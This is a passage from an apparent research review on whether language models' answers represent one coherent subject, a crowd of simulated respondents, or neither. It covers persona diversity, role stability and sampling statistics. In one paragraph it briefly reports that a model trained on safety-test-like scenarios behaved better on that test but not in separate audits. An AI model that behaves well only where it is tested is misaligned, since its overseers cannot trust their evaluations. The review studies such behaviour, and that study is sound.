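A wide spread of answers would not show whether a model is a crowd either. In the money games of Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's runs varied almost as much as people do. This could be because each run represented a different person or because the model was erratic. Telling these apart takes at least two answers from each supposed respondent, as it does with people.

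When a model gets the same prompt in a series of new conversations, a new seed changes only the random draw, so it cannot create lasting differences between respondents. Assigning different personas might create them, because each persona changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, collected the necessary pairs of answers. They created 150 simulated people in each condition and asked each of them twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". They used small models with 7 billion parameters and compared them with earlier data from people. For each word, the diversity score is the average, over all respondents, of

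|internal difference − population difference| / √2,

where the internal difference is the distance between a respondent's own two colours, and the population difference is the typical distance between different respondents' colours.

People scored 15.8, and no model scored that high. Changing the prompt raised the models' scores more than raising the temperature did. Unrelated or scrambled text at the start of the prompt raised them more than personas that specified race, gender, home town, age and job.

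Noise may explain the surprise, because this score does not fully separate noise from disagreement. Suppose every answer is either black or white, and the two are 100 apart. If half the respondents always say black and half always say white, each internal difference is 0 and the population difference is about 50. If everyone tosses a coin for each answer, the internal difference is 0 for some and 100 for others, but the population difference is still about 50. In both cases, every respondent is about 50 away from the population figure, so the two groups get the same score. A high score could therefore come from real disagreement or from random answers. The models' low scores are easier to interpret because they indicate little of either. Murthy and colleagues have further evidence of real disagreement among people, because each person's own answers generally differed less than the answers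 of different people.

Their second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They used the answers to estimate how likely a group was to hold more than one concept of the same thing. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models had much lower probabilities, and they generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals.

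Only a few models reached the human level on this task, and none of those had been through alignment, the stage of training in which a model learns from human or AI judgements about which answers are better. Alignment generally reduced diversity in both tasks. Defenders of the crowd view can partly answer this by saying that the first stage of training may produce a crowd and later stages suppress most of it, since Argyle and colleagues also used a model from before the ChatGPT era. But most of the unaligned models in Murthy and colleagues' study also fell short of the human level, and all ten models were small by current standards.

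### Neighbours in a Prisoner's Dilemma

A simulation can also reproduce how a group behaves over time while getting its members' individual behavior wrong. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment for which they had each human player's choices.

The game was a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. In each round, a player either cooperated with all of their neighbours or defected against all of them. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. One network was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other was uneven, with 604 players who had between two and sixteen neighbours each. Each network also had a control version,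 in which players' neighbours changed every round.

A language model took every player's place. Before each decision, it saw what that player's neighbours had done in the previous round and how many points they had earned. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognise the game.

Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its results were closest to the human ones. Its average level of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that it resembles people, but the selection did not guarantee a match in other ways. As in the human experiment, its cooperation fell in the early rounds, then levelled off, and was about the same on both networks.

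The next table shows how often individual players cooperated, as a share of all rounds.

| | People: average | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

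On the lattice, the simulated players varied only about two-fifths as much as people. If every player had the same 0.29 probability of cooperating in each of 50 rounds, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.064 in their cooperation rates, only slightly less than the 0.069 for Llama 4.

The uneven network looks much better, with 0.148 against 0.158. This may be because players there have different numbers of neighbours, so the same model faces different situations in different positions. Such variation would not show that the players themselves differ. When neighbours changed every round, the simulated players on this network also varied much less than people.

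Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving the players random temperatures or simple personas made little difference on the lattice. The three personas described a player as a student, gave a gender, or did both. A second model, Qwen3, also varied less than people.

They then compared Llama 4 with imaginary players who all tossed the same biased coin, with the bias set to the human average. The coin-tossers' individual cooperation rates were closer to the human distribution than Llama 4's on the uneven network with fixed neighbours and on the lattice with changing neighbours. Llama 4's were closer on the uneven network with changing neighbours. The coin-tossers had the advantage of starting from the correct average, but a simulated crowd should still match the human distribution better than they do in every condition.

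People and Llama 4 also reacted differently to their neighbours. For people, the chance of cooperating followed roughly a straight line as more neighbours cooperated, with one line for players who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected. Llama 4's reactions were often steeper and less regular, and on the lattice its reaction after defecting sloped in the opposite direction.

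Because some of the original human players may have chosen at random, the researchers replaced 20 per cent of the simulated players with ones that chose by a fair coin toss every round. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the correlation between simulated and human cooperation over time rose from 0.62 to 0.74, and the correlation between round-to-round changes from 0.15 to 0.34. With changing neighbours, the correlation over time fell on both networks, although the average error fell too.

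The random players brought the distribution of individual cooperation rates closer to the human one in three of the four conditions, and made it slightly worse on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Part of the improvement comes from mixing two kinds of player with different cooperation rates. A random player cooperates about half the time, while Llama 4 cooperates 29 per cent of the time on the lattice. If the other players had behaved as before, this mixing alone would have raised the standard deviation there from 0.069 to about 0.11.

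Adding random players did not make the other players react as people do. On the lattice, the typical error in the chance of cooperating after a cooperative move fell from 0.40 to 0.26, which is still large for a probability. The simulation might help a researcher predict the overall level of cooperation under similar conditions, but its prediction of how people would respond to more cooperative neighbours could be wrong.

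### Different models, similar answers

A researcher could try to assemble a more varied crowd from several companies' models. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and 22 models creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. The models matched or beat people on individual originality, but different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's did. This remained true when the comparison included only one model from each of seven developers. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more.

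*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models on open-ended requests. It found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models often gave similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the earlier paper measured this similarity against pairs of answers to different requests, which will usually be less alike than two answers to the same request, whoever wrote them. It adds that the earlier paper had no human baseline, and that its best-known example, about time, was among the least diverse of twelve the critics tested.

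Those objections do not apply to Wenger and Kenett, who did compare models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which covers 23 models and 13 languages, also includes human answers and finds that the models' answers cluster where people's are spread out. The size of the gap depends more on how well a model handles a language than on features of the language. Ten models from ten companies may therefore provide far fewer than ten independent opinions, and agreement among them may reflect a shared mistake.

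### Attempts to restore the missing people

Defenders of simulated crowds reply that most of these experiments used personas with very little detail. A surname, or a line giving someone's age and job, leaves out nearly everything that makes people with the same age and job disagree. Fuller descriptions, or further training on human data, might restore the variation.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the best support for this reply. In one project, researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and gave each interview to a model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the simulation matches 68 per cent, its score is 85 per cent.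 A similar project with 2,058 people reached 88 per cent on economic experiments. Other researchers trained a model called Centaur on data from psychology experiments and tested it on participants and experiments that were not in its training data.

These results are evidence that a model can use rich information about a person, but they do not show that the simulated people vary enough. If 70 per cent of a group say yes to a question, a simulation that produces yes for every person is right 70 per cent of the time and has no variation. To show enough variation, researchers would have to report the spread of the simulated answers as well as their accuracy.

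Hullman and colleagues also describe a test on 156 published experiments. Models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But some models also produced a significant effect in up to 83 per cent of the cases where the human participants had shown none. The reduced variation in the models' answers could be part of the cause, because a small difference between two groups is more likely to be statistically significant when the members of each group give nearly identical answers.

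More personal detail does not always help. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tested many ways of setting up silicon samples and checked how well each predicted the correlations in human data. The benchmark was how well one half of the human data predicted the other half. The set-ups that beat this benchmark most often mostly used little or no demographic information. This result fits poorly with the idea that backstories select the right members of a crowd.

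Variation can also come from outside the model. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to produce a reference answer and a separate statistical model to generate a personal bias for each simulated participant, then blends the two into that participant's answer. The paper reports promising results for both accuracy and the match to the distribution of human answers in tasks such as voting and product ratings. This may be a good way to build an artificial population, but it offers little support for the view that the language model was already a crowd, because all the participants share one model and the added component supplies the differences between them.

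Hullman and colleagues argue that neither better prompts nor further training can guarantee that simulated answers are free of systematic bias. For studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, they recommend also collecting answers from some real people and using these to correct the model's. In the simplest case, if a model overstates support for a policy by six points among people whose real answers are known, the researcher subtracts six points from its estimate for a larger group. The correction works even if the model's answers vary far less than people's, because it treats the model's answers as predictions about a crowd.

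## The view that each role is a subject

Each character in a simulated crowd can be coherent even if the crowd represents the public poorly. If a model answers as a miser in one conversation and as a spendthrift in the next, the two characters will disagree about money, but neither has to contradict itself. On this view, researchers should test each character's coherence separately.

Andrews turns this view into a procedure in which the tester gives the model a role, such as a weather forecaster, keeps that role for a whole batch of questions, and looks for contradictions only within the batch. The reason is simply that it isn't clear that different roles should give the same answers.

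The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets against it is guaranteed to win. Suppose a model gives rain a 60 per cent chance and a dry day 40 per cent when playing a forecaster, but 30 and 70 per cent when playing a hopeful holidaymaker. Each character's probabilities are coherent. But if both characters will bet at their own odds, a gambler can buy a ticket from the holidaymaker for 30 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and one from the forecaster for 40 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The gambler spends 70 cents and is certain to collect $1.

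If each role is a subject, the two bets reflect a disagreement about the weather between two characters, rather than a foolish pair of bets by one subject, the model. This description seems fairer to the characters, although a company that ran both and paid their debts would still lose 30 cents.

### How roles change a test

A role can be defined in very few words. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) assigns roles with a single line, "You are a character who is", followed by a description such as "a nurse", "a CEO" or "sad". Suppose the nurse prefers A to B and B to C, and the CEO prefers C to A. These answers form a circle when pooled, but a tester who groups them by role will attribute it to a difference between characters. If the nurse gives all three answers, the tester will count the circle as incoherence.

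Andrews treats contradictions between paraphrases as real violations, so the nurse's answers are also incoherent if they change when the tester only rewords the question. Under the role view, LLaMa2-7B-chat was therefore still incoherent when it reversed its moral preferences after Oh and Demberg changed only the labels on the options.

Grouping answers by role also reduces the number of pairs that could conflict. One hundred budget choices form 4,950 pairs, but if the choices come from four roles with 25 each, only 1,200 of those pairs fall within a role. The model's scores will therefore tend to rise even if the roles make no difference to its answers.

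A tester can check whether the roles have tastes of their own by shuffling their answers. If all four roles faced the same 25 budgets, she can randomly reassign the four answers to each budget among the roles and recompute the scores. If the roles do have their own tastes, the real batches should contain fewer contradictions than the shuffled ones. If the scores are about the same, grouping the answers by role makes them no more consistent than grouping them at random.

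### Experts with low scores

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) tested assigned roles with the kind of budget task that Chen and colleagues used. Wen instructed OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a "basic agent", and the model made 100 sets of 25 choices in each role. The violation counts below are apparently the number of sets out of 100 that failed GARP.

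| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, second run | 70 | 0.850 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |

Wen's explanation is that experts put the standards of their own field, such as biosafety, ahead of economic rationality. But unusual priorities don't lower a CCEI. Someone who spends every point on safety, whatever its price, scores a perfect 1, because one simple ranking accounts for all their choices.

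A score near 0.127 requires much odder choices. A shopper who spends everything on whichever good is more expensive would have a CCEI of 0.125 if one good cost eight times as much as the other on Monday and the prices swapped on Tuesday. A biotechnologist has no professional reason to shop like that. The model may have misread the prices when it was playing an expert, or the answers may have been recorded incorrectly.

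There are other reasons for caution. Wen's table lists an average CCEI of 0.873 for the GPT-3.5 data of Chen and colleagues, who reported at least 0.997 in every domain. The second run of the basic agent had fewer violations than the first but a lower CCEI. Still, the experts' scores are so far below both runs that the role instructions probably had some effect. This fits poorly with the role view, because fixing a role was supposed to give the tester a coherent subject, and the two experts were much less coherent than the basic agent, which had hardly any role.

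### Characters that grow alike

A role may also weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) told 21 models to play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels and 50 real people. A second copy of the model, acting as a user, first chatted with each character about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The character then answered a 40-item questionnaire on ten personal values.

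The topic of a chat should not change how the characters rank on a value. If Gandalf is more benevolent than an orc after a joke, he should still be more benevolent after a chat about chess. The researchers ranked the characters on each value and correlated the rankings between topics, so a correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed. The most stable model, a version of Mixtral, reached 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for real people. The two versions of GPT-3.5 reached only 0.20 and 0.15 for Tolkien's characters. In studies of people, the correlation was higher even over several years, at 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

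But a low correlation may mean either that the characters were erratic or that they were so alike that small fluctuations changed their order. For Mixtral, the second explanation fits better, at least in long chats. The correlation for Tolkien's characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43, but each character kept ranking its own ten values in much the same order. The characters' values were becoming more alike, and Kovač and colleagues suspect that this is because training pushes models towards behaving like an assistant.

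The same model ranked its values more consistently without a role than it did, on average, when playing Tolkien's characters. Without a role, the order of its ten values correlated at 0.84 between topics. The nearest human figures, from the same studies of people, are 0.66 over two years and 0.59 over eight, but a gap of years is a much harder test than a change of topic.

All of these models date from early 2024 or before, and current ones may stay in character for longer. A tester can also avoid the problem by keeping conversations short or restating the role before every question, but users who talk to a character all evening don't have that option.

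### Whether characters act as they describe themselves

Someone who claims to be generous on a questionnaire should also give money away. Kovač and colleagues let their Tolkien characters give a beggar up to ten coins. For the more stable models, benevolent characters gave more, but the correlation between benevolence and giving was below 0.3 even for the best of these models.

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, studied the link between self-description and behaviour in more detail, using nine small open models. They created up to 4,800 characters for each of nine topics, ranging from taxes to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Each character had an age, gender, home region, neighbourhood type and education level, and most were also told to lean one way on the topic. The characters rated a statement such as "Spring is better than Fall" from 1 to 5, and answered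 nine yes-or-no questions about how open they were to persuasion. They then discussed the topic in pairs, and another language model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

From research on people, Mooney and colleagues derived six expectations about who should agree with whom.

| Expectation | Models that met it, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Pairs with closer views agree more | 5 |
| Instructions to hold firm views raise agreement in like-minded pairs and lower it in opposed pairs | 1 |
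| Two characters who both reject the statement agree more than pairs whose views differ | 0 |
| Like-minded pairs agree equally on every kind of topic | 0 |
| More open pairs agree more | 7 |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | 1 |

With Gemma-3-12B, average agreement was 3.76 for pairs with identical ratings and 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. But pairs who both strongly endorsed a statement scored 4.8, while pairs who both strongly rejected it scored only 2.6. Mooney and colleagues conclude that the characters superficially resemble humans but are not internally coherent.

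Some of the failures may be due to errors by the judge. In one of the published conversations, two characters both prefer fall to spring. They praise fall and complain about spring's mud, but the judge gives them 2 out of 5 for agreement. Two opponents of immigration, who both say that it harms the country, get 1. The judge seems to have scored whether the characters agreed with the statement rather than with each other. It didn't always make this mistake, since two lovers of mountains got 5. But the same judge scored all nine models, so the mistake could help explain why none met the third and fourth expectations.

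The openness score is also flawed because it counts "yes" answers, and two of the nine questions ask whether the character is comfortable disagreeing with people and whether it stands firm under opposition. A "yes" to either suggests the character is less open to persuasion.

The result for firm views is harder to dismiss. When both characters had instructions to take a strong position, opposed pairs played by Gemma-3-12B agreed slightly more than other opposed pairs, by 0.20 points, although they should have agreed less. But the study compares averages over many pairs, so it tests whether characters behave as expected as a group. To detect one character contradicting itself, the researchers would have to compare several of that character's conversations.

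Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar gap without using a judge. They compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to ready-made replies to real people's questions. Earlier research had linked each reply to particular values or personality traits. Two values questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly (average correlation 0.74), but the ranking implied by its reply probabilities correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only about 0.3.

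When the models played people from different demographic groups, their questionnaire answers shifted as real people's do, but their preferences among the replies did not. A thin role may therefore change how a model describes itself without much changing its advice to users. The probability a model assigns to a ready-made reply is only a stand-in for what it would write freely, so richer roles and free answers might give a different result.

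### The default assistant

Most users never assign a role, so they meet the default assistant, a character that developers shape on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a page about one of the company's research teams, lists working out and implementing an "ideal persona" for Claude among the team's tasks. No other role gets so much training, and Mixtral's steadiness without a role suggests that the training can work. The default assistant should therefore be a subject if any role is.

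Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, tested how stable the default character is. They gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks (programs that organise a model's work into steps). In neutral conditions, five repetitions produced almost the same personality. The researchers then placed the model in one of 12 situations, such as being in a bar, getting divorced or losing a job.

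On scales with a maximum of 60, some of Claude Sonnet 4's trait scores rose by more than 7 points in the bar. Where GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness fell, it typically fell by about 2 points. But in AutoGen, an agent framework running the same GPT-4o-mini, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several places. The model's weights were identical, so the difference must come from the surrounding software and its instructions, which means that testing a model's character in a plain chat does not test the character of an agent built on it.

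The situations themselves are harder to interpret. An assistant has no job or spouse, so a prompt that says it has just lost its job invites the model to answer as a human being, and the new answers may belong to a new character. Someone who thinks the model is one subject would count the change against the model's coherence, while someone who thinks each role is a subject could dismiss it as a change of character.

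*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a way to detect a change of character without relying on a model's answers. It uses a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how close the model is to its default assistant character. The paper relates this measure to 15,000 user messages for each model studied. Models stayed in character when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations or how-to advice. They drifted from the assistant character when users disclosed emotional distress, asked them to reflect on their own workings or experience, or wanted creative writing in a particular voice.

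Dividing 100 points between two goods is a bounded task, so most coherence experiments may test the assistant where its character is most stable. A high score there is weak evidence about the answers a distressed user would get late in a long conversation.

The effects of training do not always carry over to other contexts. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, reports that training a model on scenarios like those in a safety test reduced its bad behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' inner workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment (how far they behave as intended). Both points concern conduct, and a model could be perfectly coherent and still behave badly. But if training gives the assistant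 one character in some contexts and leaves it with another elsewhere, its choices in those contexts may well conflict.

### When a role becomes an excuse

The freedom to dismiss contradictions between roles is open to abuse, because a tester can explain any contradiction by saying that another character was speaking. For choices between pairs of options, two characters are always enough to remove every contradiction. The tester can assign every answer that picked the alphabetically earlier option to one character and all the other answers to a second. The first character then ranks the options from A to Z and the second from Z to A, so both are coherent. This works for any set of answers, even if they were chosen by tossing a coin.

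Even a tester who doesn't look at the answers can go wrong by making the batches too small. The shopper who divides her money at random between milk and cookies almost always violates GARP over twelve Mondays and twelve Tuesdays. If a tester assigns those 24 baskets to twelve roles, with one Monday and one Tuesday each, every role has an eight-in-nine chance of passing, so on average between ten and eleven of the twelve will look coherent.

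The remedy is a rule that the tester sets before collecting any answers: *an answer belongs to the role the prompt assigned, and every contradiction within a role counts.* To apply it, the tester needs to decide four things in advance.

1. She writes down the exact words that assign each role. If a prompt assigns none, the answer belongs to the default assistant.
2. She lists what may vary within a role, such as the seed, the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, and earlier chat on unrelated topics.
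3. She gives each role enough questions that random answers would almost certainly fail.
4. She commits to reporting every role, including those that fail, alongside the scores for shuffled answers.

Under this rule, contradictions count against Gandalf if his choices change after forty messages because he has begun to sound like an assistant, and against the default assistant if Claude's choices change after a user confides in it. The job-loss prompt is still a matter of judgement, since losing a job could give even a coherent person a reason to choose differently. The tester can treat it as a new role or as a new situation for the old one, provided she decides before seeing the answers.

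Drift is the hardest case, because a model can leave its role without being told to. A defender of the assistant might point to internal measurements like those in *The Assistant Axis* and argue that another character gave the contradictory answer. That could be a fair defence if the tester set the threshold for a change of character in advance and took the measurement before the model answered. The evidence for a second character would then be independent of the contradiction it is supposed to excuse. The developer would still have to explain why a user who asked for the assistant got a different character.

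## The view that a model is neither a subject nor a crowd by default

A researcher who groups answers by the role in each prompt gets a set of respondents, but grouping the same answers by wording or by conversation would have given her different ones. On the fourth view, she should not treat any of these groups as respondents until she has evidence that the answers really divide that way.

Lin argues for this view on statistical grounds in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*. Methods for analysing a sample of people assume that they vary independently, and methods for analysing one person's repeated trials assume that the average of the trials describes that person. A model's answers may meet neither assumption, so Lin asks researchers to justify whichever one they rely on.

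### A thousand tosses of one coin

Tosses of a bent coin don't affect each other, so a researcher who tosses one 1,000 times can estimate its bias to within about three percentage points, but she learns nothing about other coins. Sampling a model's answers to one prompt in 1,000 fresh conversations is similar. Lin accepts that the answers may be independent draws from that model's distribution, but they all come from the same weights and training. Treating them as answers from 1,000 participants makes the margin of error far too small for any conclusion about a population.

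*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports an experiment in which researchers sent 240 queries each to ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, to match the number of people in their earlier studies. Like people, both models rated careful thought above intuition. On an 11-point scale, their average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points. The smallest p-value was below 10⁻¹³⁴. The similar averages are informative, but the p-value mostly shows that the same model would give much the same ratings if asked again. Sending ten times as many queries would have made the p-value even smaller without adding any independent participants.

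Averaging the answers as if they were one person's trials has a different problem. Averaging a person's repeated answers smooths out passing influences such as tiredness, but the average of a model's repeated answers can depend on temperature, a setting that the researcher chooses. Suppose a model rates a policy from 1 to 5, giving a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. Its average rating is 5 at temperature 0, 3.4 at temperature 1 and about 3.2 at temperature 2. Temperature 1 is arguably the most natural setting because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but rewording the question might still change them.

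Lin supports this view by citing *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary by Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) on *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, in which Binz and Schulz (2023) treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments. One of their puzzles shows four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. Shiffrin and Mitchell comment that context also affects people's answers, but perhaps not in the same ways. Their example is a reason to hesitate before calling a model a participant, though it has less bearing on whether a model is a population.

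In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) had already made the stronger claim that models have no opinions at all. Asking a chatbot to continue "Mao Zedong was" is asking which words are likely to come next, and the answer may depend on whether the training text was in simplified or traditional Chinese. Many philosophers would dispute that this shows models have no opinions. The statistical argument does not depend on that conclusion, because 1,000 answers from a model with firm opinions would still come from only one model.

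### Sorting answers into respondents

Budget choices raise the same pairing problem as the restaurant's two menus. Suppose a model shops for milk and cookies, and a researcher collects 90 Monday baskets and 90 Tuesday baskets, each in a new conversation. If 30 of the Monday baskets each contradict the same 30 Tuesday baskets, she can pair the baskets into 90 shoppers so that none violates GARP or so that 30 do. Pairing them at random gives about ten violations. If the shoppers were people, she could pair the baskets by who chose them.

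With 100 answers to each of 25 budgets, the number of ways to group them into 100 respondents has nearly 3,800 digits. The grouping hardly matters if the model gives almost the same answer every time, as GPT-4o did when it gave away exactly half the money in all 100 runs. It matters most when the answers vary, which is also when a researcher most wants to know whether they come from one respondent or many.

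A random seed doesn't encode preferences, so a researcher can't create a respondent by grouping all the answers generated with seed 17 and calling them respondent 17. Reusing seeds could even produce a false respondent. If the random numbers for seed 17 happen to favour the token "A", they may favour it on every question, and respondent 17 will appear to have a consistent preference that is only a bias towards the label "A".

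Asking all the questions in one conversation ties the answers together, but Lin points out that it also creates pressure towards consistency, because the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a conversation as a miser or as a spendthrift, and then keeps to whatever it said first. Every conversation will pass a test of coherence because one ranking could have produced all the answers in it, but a random draw on the first question selected that ranking. In a long conversation the effect can reverse, because recent text may outweigh the early answers and the model may then contradict them.

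The researcher can measure this pressure by writing the first answer herself. If she inserts a miserly answer into half of the conversations and an extravagant one into the other half, and the later answers match, much of the consistency comes from the transcript. People also try to be consistent within a sitting, so this result alone would not distinguish a model from a person. But a person who returns a week later usually has the same tastes.

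Some researchers settle the grouping by definition. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) uses "LLM-participants", with 60 per model in one dataset. The paper estimates how many are needed by repeatedly drawing between 5 and 60 of these participants at random, or a subset of each participant's trials, and recalculating the results. This is a sensible way to plan a study once the participants exist, but it assumes the grouping. The calculation would produce a standard error even if the participants differed only by chance.

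*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups answers by question instead. Each unit is one prompt, its paraphrases and every answer the model gave to any of them. According to the paper, counting the answers separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold for one measurement.

### How much 1,000 answers are worth

Statisticians who run surveys have long had a formula for this. If a pollster interviews several members of each household, their answers resemble one another, so ten people from one household tell her less than ten from different households. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which is due to Leslie Kish:

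design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same group. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of fully independent answers that would be equally informative.

The 1,000 answers to the question of $50 today or $60 in a month might come from 20 wordings with 50 seeds each. If answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4, so the effective sample size is 1,000/30.4, or about 33.

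If the total variance of a single answer is 1, a correlation of 0.6 means that the wording accounts for 0.6 of it and the seed for 0.4. Averaging all the answers divides the wording part by the number of wordings, giving 0.6/20 = 0.03, and the seed part by the number of answers, giving 0.4/1,000 = 0.0004. The total is 0.0304, about the same as for the average of 33 independent answers. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried only 20 wordings.

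| Wordings | Seeds per wording | Answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 625 |

If 600 of the 1,000 answers are "today", a researcher who treats them all as independent will estimate the true share at between 57 and 63 per cent. With an effective sample size of 33, the range is roughly 43 to 77 per cent, so she cannot conclude that the model usually prefers the $50.

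The correction depends on what she wants to know. If she cares only about those 20 wordings, perhaps because a bank's chatbot uses exactly those, the choice of wordings adds no uncertainty and the narrow range is right. But most researchers want to draw conclusions about the model in general. If they treat a few chosen wordings as if they were all possible wordings, they commit what psychologists call the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists worried about it in the 1960s and 1970s, when experimenters tested people on a handful of nouns and verbs and drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general.

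In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) gave GPT-4 lists of 20 words, each "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. GPT-4 was right 48.2 per cent of the time when the question came before the list, and 76.2 per cent of the time when the list came first. Each figure rests on 500 trials, so the usual margin of error is about four points, far smaller than the 28-point difference between them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it would still be a statistical mistake to assume that the margin of error for one prompt covers the result for the other.

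An effective sample size of 33 also applies to only one model. Generalising to language models as a class requires testing many models, and Lin advises researchers with fewer than about five to describe only the models they tested.

### Separating wording, persona and seed

Kish's formula accounts for one source of variation, but a comparison with people involves several. A researcher can separate them only by varying them in combination. Suppose three models rate, from 1 to 10, their willingness to wait for a larger payment, in two personas and with two wordings of the question. Each rating is an average over many seeds.

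| | Nurse, wording 1 | Nurse, wording 2 | CEO, wording 1 | CEO, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Model C | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

All three models give two 8s and two 2s, so their pooled answers have the same average and spread. In Model A, the nurse is patient and the CEO is impatient under either wording. Model B's answers depend only on the wording. In Model C, which character is patient depends on the wording, so neither has a lasting attitude to waiting. A researcher who used only the first wording would find a patient nurse and an impatient CEO in Model C too, and would mistake it for Model A.

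A design that includes every combination is called crossed. Psychologists analyse such designs with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. In human testing, a student's essay mark may depend on the topic and the examiner as well as the student, and the theory estimates how much of the variation each one causes. For a language model, the corresponding equation is

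answer = overall average + item + wording + persona + (item × wording) + (item × persona) + (wording × persona) + remainder.

An item is one question in the test. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, like the one that accounts for all the variance in Model C. If the terms vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance, and each of these variances is called a variance component. Seeds belong to the remainder, because answer 17 to one prompt has nothing in common with answer 17 to another. To separate the effects of seeds from the leftover effects of particular combinations, the researcher needs at least two answers to every combination.

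The item × persona component is especially useful for questions about preferences. When it is large, the nurse and the CEO like different things, on average across wordings and seeds, as people with different tastes do. A large persona component might mean only that the nurse rates everything higher than the CEO does.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to language models. The study estimates the components from a small pilot and then predicts how precise a larger study would be. For one model at one temperature, the main terms of the prediction are

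variance of the average = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(repeat)/(NVR),

where N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeated answers to each combination. Repeating the same prompts reduces only the last term.

In Messing's first application, four models answered 36 prompts from a safety benchmark, and three judge models rated whether the 141 usable answers were safe. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 per cent. Wording by itself and repeated answers each contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats cut the standard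 error by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

The second application was to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The selection of questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, and all the wording terms together accounted for 2.7 per cent. Asking each question three times produced between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much error as allocating the same budget according to the pilot results.

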